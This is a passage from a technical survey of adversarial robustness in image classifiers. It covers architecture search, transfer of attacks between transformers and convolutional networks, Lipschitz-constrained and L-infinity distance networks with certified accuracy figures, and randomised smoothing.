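Here $x_t$ is the current patch and $y_t$ is the output. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that VMamba, a model of this kind, resists attacks better than transformers, but that larger versions improve little. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), small versions of VMamba and a related model did better than Swin transformers under white-box attack, but the large versions did not. That comparison used the gradient sign method, which had also made Mahmood's largest transformer look fairly robust. *Mamba in Vision* (2024), a survey, says attacks exploit the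 parameters $B$ and $C$ most. These results give no good reason to expect such models to be robust at the usual budgets.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks replace the fixed activation in each unit with a learned curve on every connection, and each unit sums the outputs of its curves. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) studies them under attack, and *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing them. The design offers no obvious protection. Training can make the curves steep, and because each unit sums many of them, an attacker can add up many small changes, as in a linear unit.

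### Searching for a robust architecture

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They gave every candidate ordinary training so that any robustness would come from the architecture. The algorithm started from NSGA-Net, an existing network, and repeatedly altered its layers and connections. It scored candidates on their accuracy on clean images and after one gradient sign step at 8/255. They chose this weak attack because a stronger one would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving almost no differences in robustness to select on.

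After longer training, the winning network kept 47.88% accuracy under the single-step attack, compared with 39.73% for NSGA-Net. Under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, the winning network kept 0.13%. These figures count only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Selecting for resistance to a single step may favour networks whose loss is so sharply curved that one step misses adversarial examples, rather than networks that have fewer of them.

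The winner also gained less from adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it kept 40.40%, while NSGA-Net, with an eighth as many parameters, kept 47.13%. Over all test images, the figures are about 34% and 40%. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed different training settings, which is plausible but untested. But at an L2 budget of 0.5, the winner led NSGA-Net by 71.0% to 60.8% under the two Auto-PGD attacks.

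*Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Sapkota and colleagues, 2024) included adversarial training in the search. Its program learns to shrink a large network, and the reward depends on the smaller network's accuracy under attack after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the program cut the last stage most, consistent with the findings of Huang and colleagues. Such a search can't separate the architecture's contribution from that of training, but it selects architectures for use with adversarial training, where architectural changes have produced real gains.

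### Transfer between families

Adversarial examples often fail to transfer between transformers and convolutional networks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that perturbations made for one family lowered the other's accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.5 points, but they limited pixel changes to one intensity level, which was too small for much transfer. With a limit of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues found that examples made on a pre-trained convolutional network fooled their largest transformer 5.7% of the time, while the rate in the other direction was 42.5%. Shao and colleagues saw a similar imbalance on ImageNet. Transfer within a family was usually much higher.

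Transformers and convolutional networks may rely on partly different patterns, as the frequency tests also suggest. Bhojanapalli and colleagues noticed that perturbations for transformers line up with the edges of the patches, while those for convolutional networks don't.

A network can resist transferred adversarial examples and still fail against a direct attack. Mahmood's largest transformer resisted 94% of the examples made for the convolutional network but none of those made for it with Auto-PGD. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) likewise finds that adding attention blocks helps against transferred examples but not against white-box attacks.

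Because adversarial examples transfer poorly between transformers and convolutional networks, Mahmood and colleagues combined one of each as a defence. The pair was much more robust than either network alone against attackers who had no access to the weights. Attackers with access could defeat it using a new attack that blended the gradients of both networks. Attackers without access can also optimise one perturbation on several public networks, as Shahgir and colleagues did against commercial models.

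## Networks whose sensitivity is bounded by construction

Some architectures come with a proof that small perturbations can't change their answers. Their designers limit how much each layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so a small change in the pixels causes only a small change in the logits.

### From a margin to a guarantee

The guarantee follows from the same reasoning as the Lipschitz bounds of 2013. If the top class's logit exceeds every other by at least $M$, and each difference between two logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, a perturbation $\delta$ can reduce the lead by at most $L\|\delta\|$. Therefore, no perturbation shorter than $M/L$ can change the predicted class. Computing this distance takes a single pass through the network. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relation to certify large networks with little computation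 and to train them for longer guaranteed distances.

Under the L2 norm, designers usually give the logit vector a Lipschitz constant of 1. The difference between two logits then has a constant of at most $\sqrt2$. If the logit for the correct class, "cat", is 1.9 and the next highest is 1.5, no perturbation with an L2 norm below $0.4/\sqrt2$, or about 0.28, can change the prediction. The image therefore counts towards certified accuracy at the most common L2 budget, 36/255 (0.14), but not at 108/255 (0.42).

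A large lead guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the lead around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 needed a lead of only 0.34 to guarantee that its prediction would not change within a distance of 0.24. The limit has to be part of the design because multiplying the layer constants of an ordinary network gives a product far too large for a useful guarantee, as Szegedy and colleagues' figures for AlexNet showed.

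### Layers that preserve length

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, whatever its depth. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$, the simplest way to ensure this is spectral normalisation, which divides $W$ by its operator norm. But this scales every direction by the same factor. If a matrix stretches one direction tenfold and leaves another unchanged, the normalised matrix leaves the first unchanged and shrinks the second to a tenth. Several such layers can remove most of the signal, and with it the gaps between the logits.

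Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. They satisfy $W^\top W = I$, and there are several ways to keep a layer's weights in this form:

- A penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ pulls the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it.
- A formula can turn any matrix of free parameters $\theta$ into an orthogonal one. For example, $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ is always orthogonal, and for a 2 by 2 matrix it is simply a rotation. Training adjusts $\theta$ without any constraint.
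- The optimiser can move along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that each update multiplies the current weights by a small rotation.

Convolutions are harder to constrain, because an orthogonal filter matrix doesn't by itself make the whole convolution preserve length. Many designs therefore convert the image to frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency.

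### Why ReLU is a poor fit

A ReLU never moves two points further apart, so it meets the bound, but it also discards part of the signal. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved how this limits networks with one output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and activations that, like the ReLU, act on each unit separately and never decrease as their input increases. If the gradient of such a network's output has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

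The absolute value function shows the problem. Its slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, and it equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The input weights $(1, -1)$ and output weights $(1, 1)$ each have length $\sqrt2$, and dividing both by $\sqrt2$ to meet the limit gives $|x|/2$. Each ReLU outputs zero for half of the inputs, and the constrained weights can't compensate for this.

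Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector they form. With groups of two, for example, GroupSort turns $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$ into $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and output weights of $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ then give exactly $|x|$. Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

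The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, and *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that those with ReLUs can also approximate all such functions. In one dimension, the residual layer $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $-|x|$, because the direct path carries the negative inputs that the ReLU blocks.

### From Parseval networks to billions of parameters

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned the penalty that Szegedy's group had suggested into a training method. After each ordinary update, the method moves the weights one small step towards orthogonality. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 96.3% clean accuracy, slightly more than the same network without the constraint. They tested robustness only with single gradient sign steps. When the perturbation's norm was about 1% of the image's, accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 76.6% for the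 ordinary network and 86.8% for one with adversarial training. They reported no certified accuracy, and their weights were only approximately orthogonal.

Later designs enforced the constraint strictly and trained for large margins. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compare a 2021 network built with the Cayley transform, the 2025 network BRONet, and their own LipNeXt. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with L2 budgets. Some networks were also trained on images from a diffusion model.

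| Network | Extra generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 | Certified accuracy, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 21 million parameters | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| BRONet, 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

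LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some of the channels by one position in each direction, and uses no convolutions or attention. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with opposite edges of the image joined, preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

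Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies functions of the input by one another, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guaranteed distances comparable to those of convolutional designs.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated images in its training data, had 52.3% clean and 40.7% certified accuracy, so the much larger network's certified accuracy was only 0.5 points higher. At an L2 budget of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier design.

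These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and certification programs can contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A common method for estimating a matrix's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the guaranteed distance too large. LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic and approximate rotations, which it corrects once per pass through the data, so its certificates depend on how well the final weights satisfy the constraint.

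### Neurons that measure L-infinity distance

Orthogonal layers suit the L2 norm. For L-infinity perturbations, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum in every unit with a distance:

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b.$$

This resembles de Alfaro's units, which also respond to the largest difference from a stored centre, but it has no exponential and no adjustable weights on the differences. The proof that a unit can't magnify a perturbation is one line, the triangle inequality:

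$$\big|\,\|x+\delta-w\|_\infty - \|x-w\|_\infty\big| \le \|\delta\|_\infty.$$

If no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no unit in the first layer changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The top logit's lead over any other can therefore shrink by at most $2\varepsilon$, so a lead of $M$ guarantees that the prediction stays the same when every input changes by less than $M/2$. A lead of 0.07 is enough to certify an image at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The argument fails for L2 distances because four units that each change by $\varepsilon$ together change by an L2 distance of $2\varepsilon$.

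As with de Alfaro's units, the maximum passes a gradient to only one input, which makes training difficult. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a network directly, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed in a pass through the data. They therefore started with the smoother $\ell_p$ distance at $p = 8$, to which every input contributes, gradually raised $p$ to 1,000, and used the true maximum only for the last passes. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 56.80% clean accuracy and 33.30% certified accuracy at 8/255. A follow-up, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), raised the certified accuracy to 40.06% by changing only the training.

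Earlier Lipschitz networks had done badly under the L-infinity norm. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, a GroupSort network had 2.0% certified accuracy, compared with 92.64% for the distance network. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains part of this gap with simple logical functions. Suppose a classifier has to detect whether all $d$ black-or-white pixels are white. If a linear unit is 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm, the absolute values of its weights can sum to at most 1. The average of the pixels meets this limit, but it falls only from 1 to $1 - 1/d$ when one pixel turns black, so changing every pixel by $1/(2d)$ is enough to reach the midpoint between those two values. The minimum of the pixels falls from 1 to 0, so it tolerates changes of up to $1/2$ in every pixel.

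It has been proved that for some logical functions of $d$ inputs, no network made of norm-limited linear layers and elementwise activations can guarantee robustness to changes of more than $1/(2d)$ in each input. Networks that sort pairs of values avoid this limit, but for some functions they need a depth that grows with $d$. A distance network can compute any logical function with two layers.

The 2022 paper also introduced SortNet, which combines sorting with distance units. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists SortNet at 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The best of the newer methods in the comparison reaches 35.84% certified accuracy. At 2/255, SortNet reaches 56.94%, compared with 65.08% for the 2026 paper's own method.

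### Small budgets and one norm

An L2 budget of 36/255 is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each colour value by about two-thirds of a level out of 255, and over a 224 by 224 photograph by less than a tenth of a level. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length about twelve times that budget, so the L2 records don't apply to the usual L-infinity test. Conversely, an L-infinity certificate at 8/255 covers L2 perturbations only up to a length of 8/255, because a longer one could change a single value by more than the certificate allows.

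At the L-infinity budget of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is close to the 44.04% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 32 points lower. The best adversarially trained network reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, but its robustness is not proven. Saralajew and colleagues' RBF classifier for raw pixels also had provable robustness, but its certified accuracy was low even on MNIST.

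### Where the accuracy goes

Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues argue in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can be as accurate as ordinary ones. Dividing all of a classifier's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes the constant 1 without changing any answer. The limit therefore restricts how far the top logit can lead the others, but not the choice of class boundaries. Béthune and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the settings of the loss function, which determine how strongly training favours large leads over correct answers.

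This shows that the constraint alone doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but not that a network can have high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy together. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* tested this and found that constrained networks can fit their training images robustly, and can classify new images well when they aren't required to have large leads, but fail to classify new images robustly. The paper attributes this failure mainly to a shortage of data, as Schmidt and colleagues had predicted from theory. It also found directions that hold only a tiny share of the variation in the images but still allow accurate classification. A robust network can't rely on those directions, so it has to learn a harder task from the same images.

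The LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 support this view. Increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, a sign of overfitting. Training the larger network with added generated images raised its certified accuracy to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy, so closing the rest of the gap with more data could take an enormous number of images.

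Accuracy is limited by optimisation and network width as well as by data. Better optimisation raised distance networks from 33.30% to 40.06%, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a budget of 1 on a 400-class part of ImageNet rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as Hu and colleagues widened the network. People still classify these images accurately after changes as small as the L2 budgets in use allow, so a large unavoidable loss at those budgets seems unlikely. Such a loss is harder to rule out at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, where some altered images may be ambiguous to people too.

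### Certificates from noise

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, gives a certificate for any architecture, including transformers. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top two classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under it, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

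where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, this is about 0.64. It is the margin certificate again, because averaging over noise limits how fast the converted probabilities can change, whatever the original network does.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5 in 2019. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification has since improved such results. Diffusion classifiers can use smoothing too. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 32.7% certified accuracy at a budget of 1.5, well above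 LipNeXt's figures at a budget of 1. Certifying one image takes thousands of passes through the network or more, and the guarantee has a chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%. Smoothing also works poorly against L-infinity perturbations, because the largest budget it can usefully certify shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of input dimensions.
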